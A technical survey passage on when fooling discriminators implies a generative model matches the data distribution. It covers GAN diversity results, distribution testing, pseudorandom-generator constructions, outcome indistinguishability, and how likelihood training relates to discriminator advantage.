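In the replay argument, q can be any distribution. But many generators can't store a list of examples, and a discriminator class needs to be strong only against generators that training might produce. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) build on this idea in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*. They look for classes that can separate any two members of a given generator family almost as well as all 1-Lipschitz functions could, so that a small advantage implies a small Wasserstein distance. The class must also be small enough to estimate its advantage from a reasonable number of samples.

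For two Gaussians with bounded means and covariances, single rectified linear neurons are enough to bound the Wasserstein distance between them. The largest difference between a neuron's average outputs on the two distributions is at most the Wasserstein distance and at least about σ_min/(σ_max √d) times that distance, where d is the dimension and σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest standard deviations that the family allows. In 100 dimensions with equal standard deviations, this difference can be as small as about a tenth of the Wasserstein distance.

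In an exponential family, each distribution's log density is a weighted sum of the same statistics of the example, plus a constant. Gaussians form one such family, and sources that draw words independently form another. Suitable discriminators are weighted sums of these statistics, because r is also such a sum. If the curvature of the family's normalising function stays between two positive limits, the largest difference lies between two constant multiples of √KL.

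For image models, the most relevant family is invertible networks, the generators used in normalizing flows. The change-of-variables formula gives their log density in terms of the inverse network. In the plain layered networks that Bai and colleagues study, each layer has an invertible weight matrix, so the inverse is also a layered network. The determinants of the weight matrices don't depend on the example and can go into a constant. A discriminator only slightly deeper than the generator can therefore compute log p(x) − log q(x) for any two members of the family. By the log-ratio bound, the largest difference is at least KL(p||q) + KL(q||p). If training makes this difference small, the generator can't have dropped a substantial part of the data.

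This result needs several assumptions:

- The data distribution itself belongs to the generator family.
- The weight matrices and their inverses are bounded, and the activation function is never flat. This rules out a generator that squeezes nearly all its outputs onto a few points.
- Training finds a generator with a small advantage against the best discriminator in the class, not merely against the latest one.

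The first assumption, that real images come from an invertible network, is the most doubtful. Bai and colleagues suggest it is false, since otherwise the likelihood of Grover's flows should not have collapsed. Their second family drops the requirement that the noise have as many dimensions as the image, so the outputs can lie on a lower-dimensional surface. KL is then useless, so they add Gaussian noise to both distributions before comparing them. The resulting guarantee is in Wasserstein distance and does not bound log loss.

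The guarantee also requires many samples. For invertible networks, the error from using n samples is at most √(d⁴ log n/(δ⁴n)), where δ now stands for the smallest standard deviation of the input noise. Even with δ = 1 and ignoring constants, this bound falls below 1 for a small colour image only at about 3 × 10¹⁵ samples. The bound is a worst case, and the experiments were more encouraging. Bai and colleagues trained small networks to generate points on a circle and on a spiral. At intervals they trained a new discriminator on fresh samples, and its advantage rose and fell with the true Wasserstein distance. In other experiments, with invertible networks, the advantage tracked KL even when the discriminators had an ordinary design.

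They conclude that GANs may lack variety because training stops short rather than because the discriminator class is too weak. In their experience, a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's images from real ones. If so, the generator has not fooled the class, and the small-support theorem doesn't apply to it. Arora and Zhang's finding that variety grows with the size of the discriminator is evidence for a weak class instead. It would help to take a generator known to lack variety and train a new discriminator of the same size on its images until the discriminator stops improving. If the new discriminator still can't tell that generator's images from real ones, a weak class is the more likely cause.

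### How many samples does a test of the whole class need?

Suppose a developer wants to certify that a generator fools a class of discriminators. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,060 outputs are enough to estimate one fixed discriminator's average score to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence. Estimating the averages of all million-bit discriminators at once, with the same accuracy and confidence, takes 139 million outputs. The number of stored examples in the replay argument is the same, because in both cases a sample has to reproduce every average in the class.

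Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, study this problem for discriminators that answer only yes or no. Their tester receives samples from an unknown distribution and a full description of a reference distribution. It must accept if the two are the same and reject if some discriminator in the class has an advantage above ε. In their example, the samples come from patients with a disease, and the tester must decide whether the patients' medical features are distributed as in the general population or whether some simple decision tree picks out a group that is overrepresented among the patients.

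The basic tester estimates every discriminator's average and rejects if any is off by more than ε/2. It needs on the order of D/ε² samples, where D is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of the million-bit class is at most a million. Because each estimate must now be accurate to ε/2, the Hoeffding calculation gives about 555 million samples for ε = 0.05. An unrestricted test of total variation needs far more samples. Checking that n-bit strings are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, which is infeasible even for a few hundred bits.

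A developer usually has only samples of the real data, not a description of p. The approach still works, but it needs large samples of both real and generated data. With the simple calculation, where each average must be accurate to ε/4, it needs about 2.2 billion examples of each.

Some classes need fewer samples than their VC dimension suggests. Bun and colleagues give sharper limits in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in the class can fit random labels on m examples from the reference distribution p. If the fit is poor, about m samples are enough for the test. If the fit is good, the test needs at least on the order of √m. The proof of the lower limit uses a replay generator that draws m examples from p and keeps a random half. Some discriminator in the class fits the random split, so at least one of the two halves is far from p, but a tester with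 many fewer than √m outputs will probably see no repeats and can't tell the half from p. The number of samples needed can be near either limit, depending on the class. For unions of k intervals on a line, √k samples suffice at a fixed ε, while other classes need nearly as many samples as their VC dimension.

Even with enough samples, the basic tester can't handle 2^1,000,000 discriminators, because it goes through them one by one. Bun and colleagues have faster methods for a few simple classes, such as halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of n features with a threshold. For halfspaces with a Gaussian reference, the running time is about n to a power that grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400, so this method too is of more theoretical than practical interest.

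In practice, developers train one discriminator and measure its accuracy on new examples. Because accuracy is one half plus half the advantage, 60 per cent accuracy on a large, balanced set of new examples shows that ε, the largest advantage in the class, is at least 0.2. Accuracy of 51 per cent shows only that ε is at least 0.02, because the same network might reach 90 per cent with different weights that training failed to find.

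If the training method were guaranteed to get close to the best discriminator in the class, a trained discriminator's failure to tell generated samples from real ones would be good evidence that no other in the class can do much better. The fast methods for halfspaces rely on such guarantees, but the ordinary training of a large neural network has none. The discriminator from adversarial training provides particularly weak evidence, because the generator's weights were adjusted to defeat it. A new discriminator trained to convergence on fresh samples, as in the experiments of Bai and colleagues, provides better evidence, and several with different designs are better still.

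Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, include a score of this kind in a protocol for evaluating generated data. The score is 1 if a trained classifier does no better than chance and 0 if it separates real from generated examples perfectly. They stress that the score depends on the classifier's capacity and on the features it receives. They also subtract a margin for sampling error, which requires a value for the discriminator's capacity. They use an approximate value of 50 in the main experiments and caution that the adjusted scores are not formal confidence bounds.

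## Would fooling every efficient discriminator be enough?

The replay generator in the last section fools discriminators that are too small to hold its list of stored examples, but a larger discriminator would detect it. A stricter requirement is that a generator fool every efficient discriminator, meaning every one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of its input. If a standard assumption in cryptography is true, a generator can meet this requirement and still be far from the data.

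### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Suppose a function G turns 100-bit seeds into 200-bit strings. There are 2^100 seeds, so G can output at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, or one in 2^100. Let p be the uniform distribution over all 200-bit strings, and let q be the distribution of G's output for a random seed.

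A discriminator with no time limit can try every seed and flag a string if some seed produces it. It flags every generated string but flags a random string with probability at most 2^−100, so its advantage is practically 1. KL(p||q) is infinite because q gives probability zero to nearly every string that p produces.

But trying every seed is slow. A computer that tested 10^18 seeds a second would need about 40,000 years, and each extra bit in the seed doubles the time. Cryptographers believe that well-designed generators allow no shortcut, meaning that as the seed gets longer, the advantage of any efficient test shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the seed's length. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP, which is itself an open problem. Checking a proposed seed is easy because it only requires running G and comparing the output. If P equalled NP, finding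 the seed would be easy too, and the test would be efficient.

The replay generator has to be larger than the discriminators it fools, whereas a pseudorandom generator can be much smaller. We know by counting that the pseudorandom generator's log loss on random strings is infinite, but its likelihoods can't be computed efficiently, and no efficient test can even tell whether it gives a particular string any probability. A generator whose probabilities are easy to compute, such as a language model, could not fool every efficient discriminator in this way when p is uniform, because a discriminator could compute q(x) and flag every string with q(x) above 2^−200, which is the best possible test.

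### Neural networks as pseudorandom generators

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, extended this idea to continuous data by asking whether a generator that fools every discriminator network of polynomial size must be close to the data in Wasserstein distance. KL would have been too strict, since it can be infinite when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Exponentially large discriminators would guarantee closeness, since they can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but they would be too large to run.

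Fooling every polynomial-size discriminator does not guarantee that a generator's distribution is close to the target, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. "Local" means that each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, such as five, however long the seed is. Under this assumption, Chen and colleagues construct a constant-depth, polynomial-size generator from rectified linear units (ReLUs). No ReLU discriminator of polynomial depth, size and Lipschitz constant has more than a tiny advantage in distinguishing the generator's output from the target, yet the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions stays above a fixed constant.

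The target can be any distribution that a constant-depth ReLU network produces from uniform noise, provided it is diverse, meaning that no distribution on 2^m points comes close to it, where m is the length of the generator's seed. Uniform noise in a high-dimensional cube is diverse, and so are the outputs of many random networks whose layers get steadily wider. Some other network of the same kind matches the target perfectly, so the failure isn't due to too weak a generator family. More training data wouldn't help, because the theorem is about the true averages under p and q.

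The first of the proof's three stages handles bits. Any function of five bits fits into a small ReLU network, so a local pseudorandom generator becomes a network with one small block per output. Counting shows that its outputs are far from uniform. With bits written as 1 and −1, two different strings are at least 2 apart, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 2(1 − 2^(m−d)) for m input bits and d output bits. If a ReLU discriminator could separate the generated strings from random ones, some cut-off would turn it into a yes-or-no test with a noticeable advantage, because the discriminator is Lipschitz and its outputs cluster around their averages. A polynomial-size circuit could carry out that test, which would contradict the assumption that the generator is pseudorandom.

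The second stage produces continuous outputs. Eight bits, read as a binary fraction, give a multiple of 1/256 between 0 and 1, and longer groups give a finer approximation to uniform noise. Chen and colleagues feed these numbers into the network that defines the target. If a discriminator could distinguish the result from the target distribution, combining it with the target network would give a polynomial-size discriminator for the original bits, and the first stage rules out such a discriminator.

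The third stage replaces the random bits in the seed with Gaussian noise, the usual input to a GAN. Two ReLUs form a steep ramp that outputs −1 for inputs below −ξ and 1 for inputs above ξ. With 100 inputs and ξ = 0.0001, all 100 outputs are exactly −1 or 1 in more than 99 per cent of draws. The ramp must be steeper when the discriminator is permitted a smaller advantage. For generators with a polynomial Lipschitz constant, the proof therefore shows that the advantage can be made smaller than any chosen inverse polynomial, but not smaller than all of them at once.

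The result assumes local pseudorandom generators, rather than ordinary ones that need not be local, because converting an arbitrary circuit into a ReLU network can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth. A generator with such a large Lipschitz constant would be more powerful than the discriminators, so it would be less surprising that it fooled them.

### How good is the evidence for the assumption?

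Oded Goldreich proposed the leading candidate for a local pseudorandom generator. It computes each output bit by applying the same simple rule to a few bits of the seed, whose positions are chosen at random in advance and then fixed. Chen and colleagues cite proofs that several families of attack fail against it, including methods based on linear algebra and on backtracking search. Cryptographers also used local generators in a 2021 construction of program obfuscation, so many of them take seriously the assumption that such generators are secure. But the proofs cover only particular kinds of attack, and a new kind could still succeed.

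A second theorem by Chen and colleagues shows why even a partial proof would be hard to find. Suppose someone proved, without assumptions, that an explicit generator with modest stretch fools constant-depth ReLU discriminators only slightly larger than its output. A circuit that was good at determining whether any seed produces a given string would be a discriminator, so this task would have to be hard for small threshold circuits, whose gates compare a weighted sum with a cut-off much as neurons do. That hardness would prove TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, meaning that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot compute everything that logarithmic-depth circuits of ordinary logic gates can. In 2022, the best known lower bounds for threshold circuits were barely above linear and had not improved in over two decades.

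Proofs of this general kind have looked more attainable since November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and a proof by OpenAI that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. He had not expected a lower bound on that exponent to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) says its writer had never considered that someone might prove 9/4 optimal. These results concern arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, so they do not settle the question for threshold circuits.

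Chen and colleagues also tested Goldreich's construction, stretching a 50-bit seed to 200 bits. Each output bit was the product of three seed bits and the logical AND of two more. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 neurons, to separate these outputs from random strings. The test loss never fell below that of a discriminator that always answers one half. Yet the two distributions are very different, since a counting argument shows that more than 99 per cent of 200-bit strings differ in over 40 positions from every string the generator can produce.

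The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems because the generator is so small. There are 19,600 ways to choose three seed bits from 50, and 200 outputs form 19,900 pairs. If the positions are chosen randomly, we would expect about one pair of outputs to multiply the same three seed bits. Those bits cancel when the two outputs are compared, so the outputs agree at least 62.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. A discriminator with just two ReLU neurons could check this pair alone and have an advantage of at least 0.125. Either this generator happened to have no such pair, which has a probability of roughly one third, or training failed to find it. Such pairs become rare in longer versions of the generator if the number of outputs grows more slowly than m^1.5.

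The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training finds such generators, and Chen and colleagues think this is quite unlikely. The discriminator's score favors neither a pseudorandom imitation nor the true distribution, so the outcome depends on the architecture and the path that training takes. Existing GANs may never fool every efficient discriminator, since Bai and colleagues found that a well-trained discriminator can often tell their samples from real data.

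### Does an undetectable difference matter?

Chen and colleagues suggest that closeness to p may be too strong a goal. Suppose a hospital tests its scheduling software on synthetic patient records, and the software crashes more often on these than on real ones. Then running the software and checking for a crash is an efficient discriminator. So if the records fool every efficient discriminator, no program the hospital can feasibly run will crash noticeably more often on them. The same reasoning justifies using pseudorandom numbers in place of random ones in computer simulations.

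The guarantee weakens only gradually when a test uses many examples. If k real examples are replaced with generated ones, one at a time, each replacement changes an efficient test's probability of accepting by at most ε, so the test's advantage on all k is at most kε. With a negligible ε, the guarantee also rules out a generator that never produces a kind of example making up 1 per cent of the data, provided that an efficient program can recognise that kind.

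*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to programs that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. Each patient has only one outcome, so nobody can directly check a predicted survival chance of 70 per cent for an individual. The paper therefore treats the predictor as a generative model that draws an outcome for each real patient using the predicted probability. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if no discriminator in a given class has an advantage above ε in distinguishing patients paired with real outcomes from patients paired with generated ones.

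In their central example, half the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient test on their records separates the two groups. A predictor that gives every patient a 50 per cent chance of survival therefore satisfies the definition. Its log loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per patient, compared with zero for a predictor given each patient's group. The whole likelihood gap is relative to a predictor that can't be run efficiently, because any efficient predictor that did noticeably better than 0.693 would help to separate the groups.

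The strength of the guarantee depends on what the discriminator can see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the predictor at four levels of access. At the lowest level, the board sees only patients and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each patient. At the third, it can also query the predictor about any patient, and at the fourth, it also gets the predictor's code.

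Seeing the predictions can help the board catch errors that the outcomes alone don't reveal. Suppose every patient has an even chance of survival, but the program predicts a 90 per cent chance for half of them and 10 per cent for the rest, based on an irrelevant digit in their files. If the board's tests ignore that digit and use only the outcomes, they can't tell real data from generated data, since half the patients survive in both. If the board also sees the predictions, it can compare them with the outcomes. The outcome with the higher predicted probability occurs in 90 per cent of the generated cases but only 50 per cent of the real ones, an advantage of 0.4.

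For the two lower levels, a predictor of size about s/ε² can always fool discriminators of size s, however complicated the real process is. Discriminators that can query the predictor are harder to fool. If the board can make r queries, the predictor that Dwork and colleagues construct has size s × r^O(1/ε²). They also prove, under plausible assumptions, that no predictor at the top two levels can have size polynomial in both s and 1/ε. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should be able to query the program, not just see its past predictions.

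### Single objects and data without a distribution

Indistinguishability can also be a sensible criterion where likelihood is awkward to use. In *Generative Models of Huge Objects*, Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold (2023) study models of a single enormous object, such as the Web or a social network. Even the maximum-likelihood model usually has a tiny probability of producing exactly that object. For example, if a model links each pair among 1,000 people with probability one half, every particular network has a probability of 2^−499,500. Hu and colleagues argue that it may be more natural to ask whether the model passes a meaningful set of tests, such as tests of how often a random link runs from one given group of people to another.

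Hu and colleagues also recognise that some differences matter even if no efficient test can detect them. Many ciphers use a pseudorandom permutation, which scrambles n-bit strings so that no two inputs share an output. A pseudorandom function that sometimes gives two inputs the same output passes the same tests, as long as they make far fewer than 2^(n/2) queries. But it would be useless for these ciphers, because the receiver has to reverse the scrambling. Hu and colleagues therefore add a requirement called truthfulness, which says that every object the model generates must have a stated global property. For example, they show how to learn models of yes-or-no functions that always have exactly the right number of yes answers, even though no efficient test could count them.

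Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, drop the assumption that a true distribution exists. At each step, their algorithm sees some context and announces a distribution over possible outcomes. It then sees the real outcome, which an adversary may have chosen. The algorithm picks each distribution to correct the errors in its earlier ones. After T steps, for every test in a stated class, its average on real outcomes and its average on generated outcomes differ by at most a constant divided by √T.

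For text, one such class consists of linear functions of a fixed network's representation of the preceding tokens. If the representation and the test's weights both have length at most 1, the difference is at most 0.04 after 10,000 tokens. This guarantee covers only a limited class, not every efficient discriminator, and a model can meet it and still have infinite log loss. In the same paper's rainfall example, the algorithm forecasts rain in all 50 US states so that the means and the correlations between states pass every linear test. But each day's forecast allows only 51 possible rainfall patterns, and the real pattern will almost never be one of them, so the forecast gives it zero probability.

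### Fooling discriminators larger than the model

A pseudorandom generator can fool discriminators much more complex than itself because its target is pure randomness. A specific, complicated target is harder to imitate. Hu and colleagues give an example of a function that a discriminator can tell apart from every model much simpler than itself. Roughly, the discriminator computes the function and checks the model's answers. A regularity lemma that Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009 seems consistent with this limit. It provides a simulator, a randomised circuit that imitates a function's answers, which has size about s/ε² but fools only discriminators of size up to s.

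Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, avoid the limit by reversing the order of the choices. The impossibility argument fixes the simulator's size and then uses a function that is too hard for it, whereas Dwork and Tankala fix the function first and then choose the size. They show that for every yes-or-no function of n bits, there is some size s at which a simulator fools all discriminators of size up to s^100, with ε = 0.1. This holds even if no circuit of size s can compute the function accurately.

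The proof can start from a trivial simulator. If some discriminator within the size limit has an advantage above ε, it is added to the simulator as a correction. Each correction reduces the simulator's mean squared error by at least ε². The error starts at no more than 1, so ε = 0.1 allows at most 100 corrections. Each correction may raise the simulator's size to roughly its 100th power, and the size limit for discriminators rises with it. After 100 corrections the exponent could reach 100^100, or 10^200. Dwork and Tankala give n^(10^300) as a safe upper limit for s.

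No simulator of that size could exist, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. An advantage of 0.1 is also a loose standard, because a simulator could get an easily recognised tenth of the inputs completely wrong and still meet it. The result is still useful in proofs. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), which supersedes the earlier paper, Dwork and Tankala use supersimulators to study what efficient tests can learn about a function from a few labelled samples. Such tests detect essentially only the function's average on each part of some partition of the inputs, and a fairly small circuit can compute which part an input belongs to.

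### Keys and computing power

The case for ignoring undetectable differences depends on nobody having extra information. Anyone who knows which seed produced a 200-bit string can run G once and confirm where the string came from. If a lottery draws its numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a gambler who learns the seed knows every number in advance, even though the draws pass every efficient statistical test.

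A designer can also build in a secret key that identifies all of a generator's outputs. Suppose each output consists of 100 random bits followed by 100 bits that a pseudorandom function computes from them using the key. The outputs look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can check with a single computation whether the second half matches the first. A truly random string would pass this check with probability 1 in 2^100. Imitations can carry hidden messages in a similar way.

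Strictly speaking, this generator does not fool every efficient discriminator, because a discriminator with the key built in is small and fast. It fools only those that people without the key can find. An outside tester would have trouble distinguishing it from a generator that fools every efficient discriminator, because every discriminator the tester trains will fail against both. The generators that Chen and colleagues construct do fool every efficient discriminator. No fixed key of polynomial length lets a discriminator recognize their outputs in general, though the seed of a particular output still reveals that it was generated.

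More computing power can also expose a generator. The theory describes how the computation needed for an attack grows with the length of the seed, so it doesn't show how long a particular generator will stay safe. The 50-bit seeds in the experiment are already too short, since a computer testing a billion seeds a second would try them all in 13 days. Searching 100-bit seeds takes 2^50 times as much work. If the price of computing halved every two years, that search would cost as much in a century as the 50-bit search does today, and anyone who had kept the old outputs could then test them.

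A better algorithm could arrive much sooner. In *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Voss (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for puzzles with more than 10^10,000 variables. The refutation does not undermine the theorem of Chen and colleagues, because the theorem requires only that attacks take more than polynomial time, not that they take exponential time.

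New measurements can have the same effect as new algorithms. In the example of patients who are already certain either to survive or to die, a blood test might one day separate the two groups. A prediction of 50 per cent for everyone would then no longer be the best available, and doctors who kept using it would be ignoring information they could act on.

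## Does training on likelihood also fool discriminators?

Training against a discriminator can leave a generator with a very poor log loss. Likelihood training is safer, because by Pinsker's inequality a generator whose log loss is close enough to the entropy of the data fools every discriminator. But nobody knows the entropy of real text, so nobody can tell whether a language model is close enough. It would be more useful to know what follows if a model has the lowest log loss that models of its kind can reach.

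A model's low log loss generally tells us very little about whether it will fool a discriminator. In the ages example from Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, no uniform model has a lower log loss than the one that stops at 119, but a discriminator that flags everyone aged 100 or older has an advantage of almost 0.17 against that model.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues blame the weak family of models, and extending the family slightly supports their explanation. Suppose one real person in 10,000 is 100 or older, and the model can set that group's total probability separately while staying uniform within the group and among younger ages. Likelihood training then sets that probability to 1 in 10,000, which lowers the log loss from 4.79 to 4.61 nats and the discriminator's advantage to zero. The surplus of centenarians had lowered the uniform model's likelihood, but that model could remove the surplus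 only by giving the oldest person a probability of zero.

### Models built from features

The extended model is a simple log-linear model, which is another name for a member of an exponential family. Such a model has a list of features f₁, …, f_d, each giving every example a number from 0 to 1, and a weight θᵢ for each feature:

q(x) = exp(θ₁f₁(x) + … + θ_d f_d(x)) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The log loss is log Z − Σ θᵢ E_p fᵢ, and its derivative with respect to one weight is

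E_q fᵢ − E_p fᵢ.

This is exactly the advantage of fᵢ as a discriminator. The log loss is convex in the weights, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and at the minimum every derivative is zero. The likelihood optimum therefore fools every feature and every weighted sum of features. Unlike the earlier result for exponential families, this one doesn't require the data to come from the family, but it covers only the features and their weighted sums.

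The simplest language model of this kind draws every word independently, and its features are word counts. Likelihood training just counts the words in the data. An adversarial method would generate text, detect that "the" is too rare in it, raise the weight of "the" and repeat. If it ever converged, it would reach the same counts, which is why Alvarez-Melis and colleagues ask in their title whether GANs are overkill for language.

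Discriminators outside the list can still succeed. Suppose a model of ages whose only feature is age, so that q(n) is proportional to exp(−θn). Likelihood training matches the average age. If that average is 33, about 5 per cent of the ages the model generates are 100 or more, far more than in real data, so a discriminator that checks for such ages can detect the difference.

In a neural language model, the last layer multiplies a vector describing the context by a separate weight vector for each possible next token. By the same calculation, when this layer's gradient is zero, each component of the context vector times an indicator for a particular next token has the same average over the training text whether the next token is real or drawn from the model. Each of these products is a discriminator, so with 4,000 components and 50,000 tokens, the model fools 200 million discriminators at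 once, but each scores only a single token after a real prefix.

### Folding a discriminator into the model

What if someone finds a successful discriminator that is not among the features? Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show how to use it to improve the model. If f has an advantage of a, define

q'(x) = q(x) e^(−a f(x)) / Z,

which makes the outputs that f flags less probable. The log loss falls by −log Z − a E_p f. Since log Z ≤ Z − 1, and e^(−af) ≤ 1 − af + a²f²/2, log Z is at most −a E_q f + a²/2. The fall is therefore at least

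a(E_q f − E_p f) − a²/2 = a²/2.

In the running example, with p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a uniform generator, the best discriminator flags B and C.

| Model | A, B, C | Log loss, nats | Advantage of flagging B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform generator | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.267 |
| After reweighting by e^(−0.267f) | 0.395, 0.303, 0.303 | 1.036 | 0.205 |
| After reweighting by e^(−1.10f) | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.950 | 0 |

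One step cuts the log loss by 0.063 nats, more than the guaranteed 0.036. The last row uses the weight that minimises the log loss. The step applies the same exponential reweighting that a KL-penalised reward produces, and too large a weight makes the model overshoot. A weight equal to the advantage never overshoots, because the step leaves at least three quarters of the advantage in place.

The relationship also holds in reverse. If q' has a lower log loss than q, and their probabilities never differ by more than a factor of K, then a rescaled log(q/q') is a discriminator against q with an advantage of at least the difference in log loss divided by 2 log K. For the generator that emits C one time in a million, correcting the fault lowers the log loss by 1.06 nats, but K is 100,000, so the guaranteed advantage is only 0.046.

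Some flaws, by contrast, are easy to detect but barely reduce likelihood. Suppose a discriminator flags 80 per cent of a model's stories and 20 per cent of human ones. Reweighting the model's stories by whether they are flagged, with the best possible weights, lowers the log loss by the KL divergence between the two flag rates, 0.83 nats per story. For stories of 500 tokens, that is less than 0.002 nats per token. A slightly imperfect training run could easily miss a gain that small, which may be one reason likelihood-trained models with good log losses still have faults that readers notice.

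If q and f are both neural networks, q' is also a neural network, with f as an extra input to its last layer. So whenever a network can detect a model's output, a somewhat larger model has a lower log loss. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer to train the larger model from the start. They don't claim that likelihood is always the better objective. For large images in particular, models that compute exact probabilities pixel by pixel are slow.

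Computing Z for whole documents means summing over every possible document. They avoid this by having the discriminator judge one token at a time. It sees a real prefix followed by either the real next token or one from the model, so Z is a sum over the vocabulary only. If the discriminator's advantage is b, each step lowers the log loss of an N-token document by at least Nb²/2. Starting from a model that gives 50,000 tokens equal probability, it takes at most about 2,200 steps to bring the advantage below 0.1.

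To check this, they trained SeqGAN, a text GAN, and used its discriminator to adjust the generator's next-word probabilities. The log loss fell by at least the guaranteed amount. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning with such a discriminator as the reward made SeqGAN's log loss worse, so the discriminator contained information that could improve the log loss, but reinforcement learning had not used it to do so.

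These results are about log loss on the training sample. A discriminator that has memorised the sample can flag everything else and get an advantage close to 1. Folding that discriminator into the model would push the model towards reproducing its training examples. To avoid this, developers would have to measure the advantage on fresh data.

### Discriminators that see several tokens

A model can predict the next token fairly well on average and still write text that is easy to recognise as generated. For example, a model that chooses each word from the previous two will break grammatical rules that span four or more words. Cao and Vempala therefore study discriminators that see k generated tokens at a time.

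A next-k-token distinguisher receives a real document up to some position, followed by k more tokens that are either the real continuation or one the model generated. It answers 1 for "generated" or 0 for "real". Its advantage is the share of generated continuations it labels 1 minus the share of real continuations it labels 1, averaged over documents and positions.

Improving the model with such a discriminator is harder than before, because windows that start at neighbouring positions overlap and can't all be reweighted separately. Reweighting only one window per document would gain too little. Cao and Vempala instead cut each document into consecutive blocks of k tokens. There are k ways to do this, depending on where the first block starts. The overall advantage a is a weighted average over these k divisions, so at least one of them has an advantage of a or more. Reweighting all the blocks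 in that division lowers the KL divergence by at least a²/2 per block, by the calculation above. Since there are at least n/(2k) blocks,

KL(p||q) − KL(p||q') ≥ a²n/(4k).

That is a²/(4k) nats per token. For an advantage of 0.1 and a window of 10 tokens, this is 0.00025 nats per token, or 0.25 nats over a document of 1,000 tokens. In long documents the number of blocks is close to n/k, so the guaranteed gain is nearly twice as large.

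The argument extends a theorem Andrew Yao proved in 1982. Yao showed how to turn any test that distinguishes a source of bits from random bits into a predictor that guesses some bit from the preceding ones better than chance.

### When a larger model barely improves

Cao and Vempala remove the need to find the discriminator by comparing two models of slightly different sizes, each with the lowest log loss possible for its size.

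The larger model has the lowest loss for its size. Suppose its loss is less than 0.00025 nats per token below the smaller model's. Then, without any search, we can rule out a discriminator that is small enough to fit into the difference in size and has an advantage of more than 0.1 over 10 tokens against the smaller model. Combining such a discriminator with the smaller model would produce a model no bigger than the larger one, with a loss more than 0.00025 nats per token below the smaller model's. The larger model's loss would have to be at least that low, which contradicts the measured difference.

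In general, if the improvement is less than ε²/(4k), no discriminator within the size and time limits has an advantage above ε. The loss can't keep improving by that much forever, because it can't fall below zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so at most about 43,000 steps up in size can each improve the loss by 0.00025 nats or more. If the developer picks the starting size at random from ten times as many sizes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the first comparison is enough.

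### Size and running time

The models in the theorem are recurrent neural networks, which read text token by token and carry information forward in a set of internal values. If the discriminators have up to ℓ nodes, the final model needs a number of nodes on the order of

k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴

for a fixed vocabulary. Document length doesn't appear in this formula. A simple construction would need two copies of the old model at each step, one to remember the text so far and one to try out continuations, so the size would double every time. Cao and Vempala duplicate only the internal values that the network needs to remember, which keeps the growth polynomial. They also bound the number of bits in each value, so the network can't hide a large computation inside very long numbers.

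However, the constants are large. For discriminators of 1,000 nodes, a vocabulary of 50,000, ε = 0.1 and k = 10, their recipe starts with a network of about 32 trillion to 3.9 quadrillion nodes.

Running time is a much worse problem. To reweight a block, the model has to consider every possible continuation of k tokens, and each step of the construction repeats this for the model produced by the step before. The bound on running time is the discriminator's own running time multiplied by

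(k2^k)^O(k/ε²)

for a small vocabulary, which puts k² in the exponent. In the example with 50,000 tokens, the time limit at the smallest size is a number with more than two million digits. Cao and Vempala think that an exponential cost is unavoidable for some data, such as text that contains the prime factors of large numbers. For more structured data, methods such as dynamic programming could replace the full enumeration.

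### Do the assumptions hold for real models?

The introduction to the paper mentions approximate minimisation, but the proof uses the exact minimum for each size. The argument can be adapted to allow for error. The smaller model need not be optimal at all, since a discriminator can be folded into any model. If the larger model's loss is η nats per token above the best possible for its size, the argument gives

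a² < ε² + 4kη.

For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, an error of 0.00025 nats raises the limit on the advantage from 0.1 to 0.14. An error of 0.01 nats raises it to 0.64, and at 0.025 nats the guarantee disappears. No known method can certify that a large network is that close to its optimum. The optimum may also be a strange network that enumerates continuations, and there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would find it.

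Even with perfect training, the theorem would not apply to two ordinary language models. It assumes the larger model has enough time to run the smaller one on every possible continuation. The models that developers compare have far less extra time than that, so their losses could level off while a small discriminator could still distinguish their output from real text.

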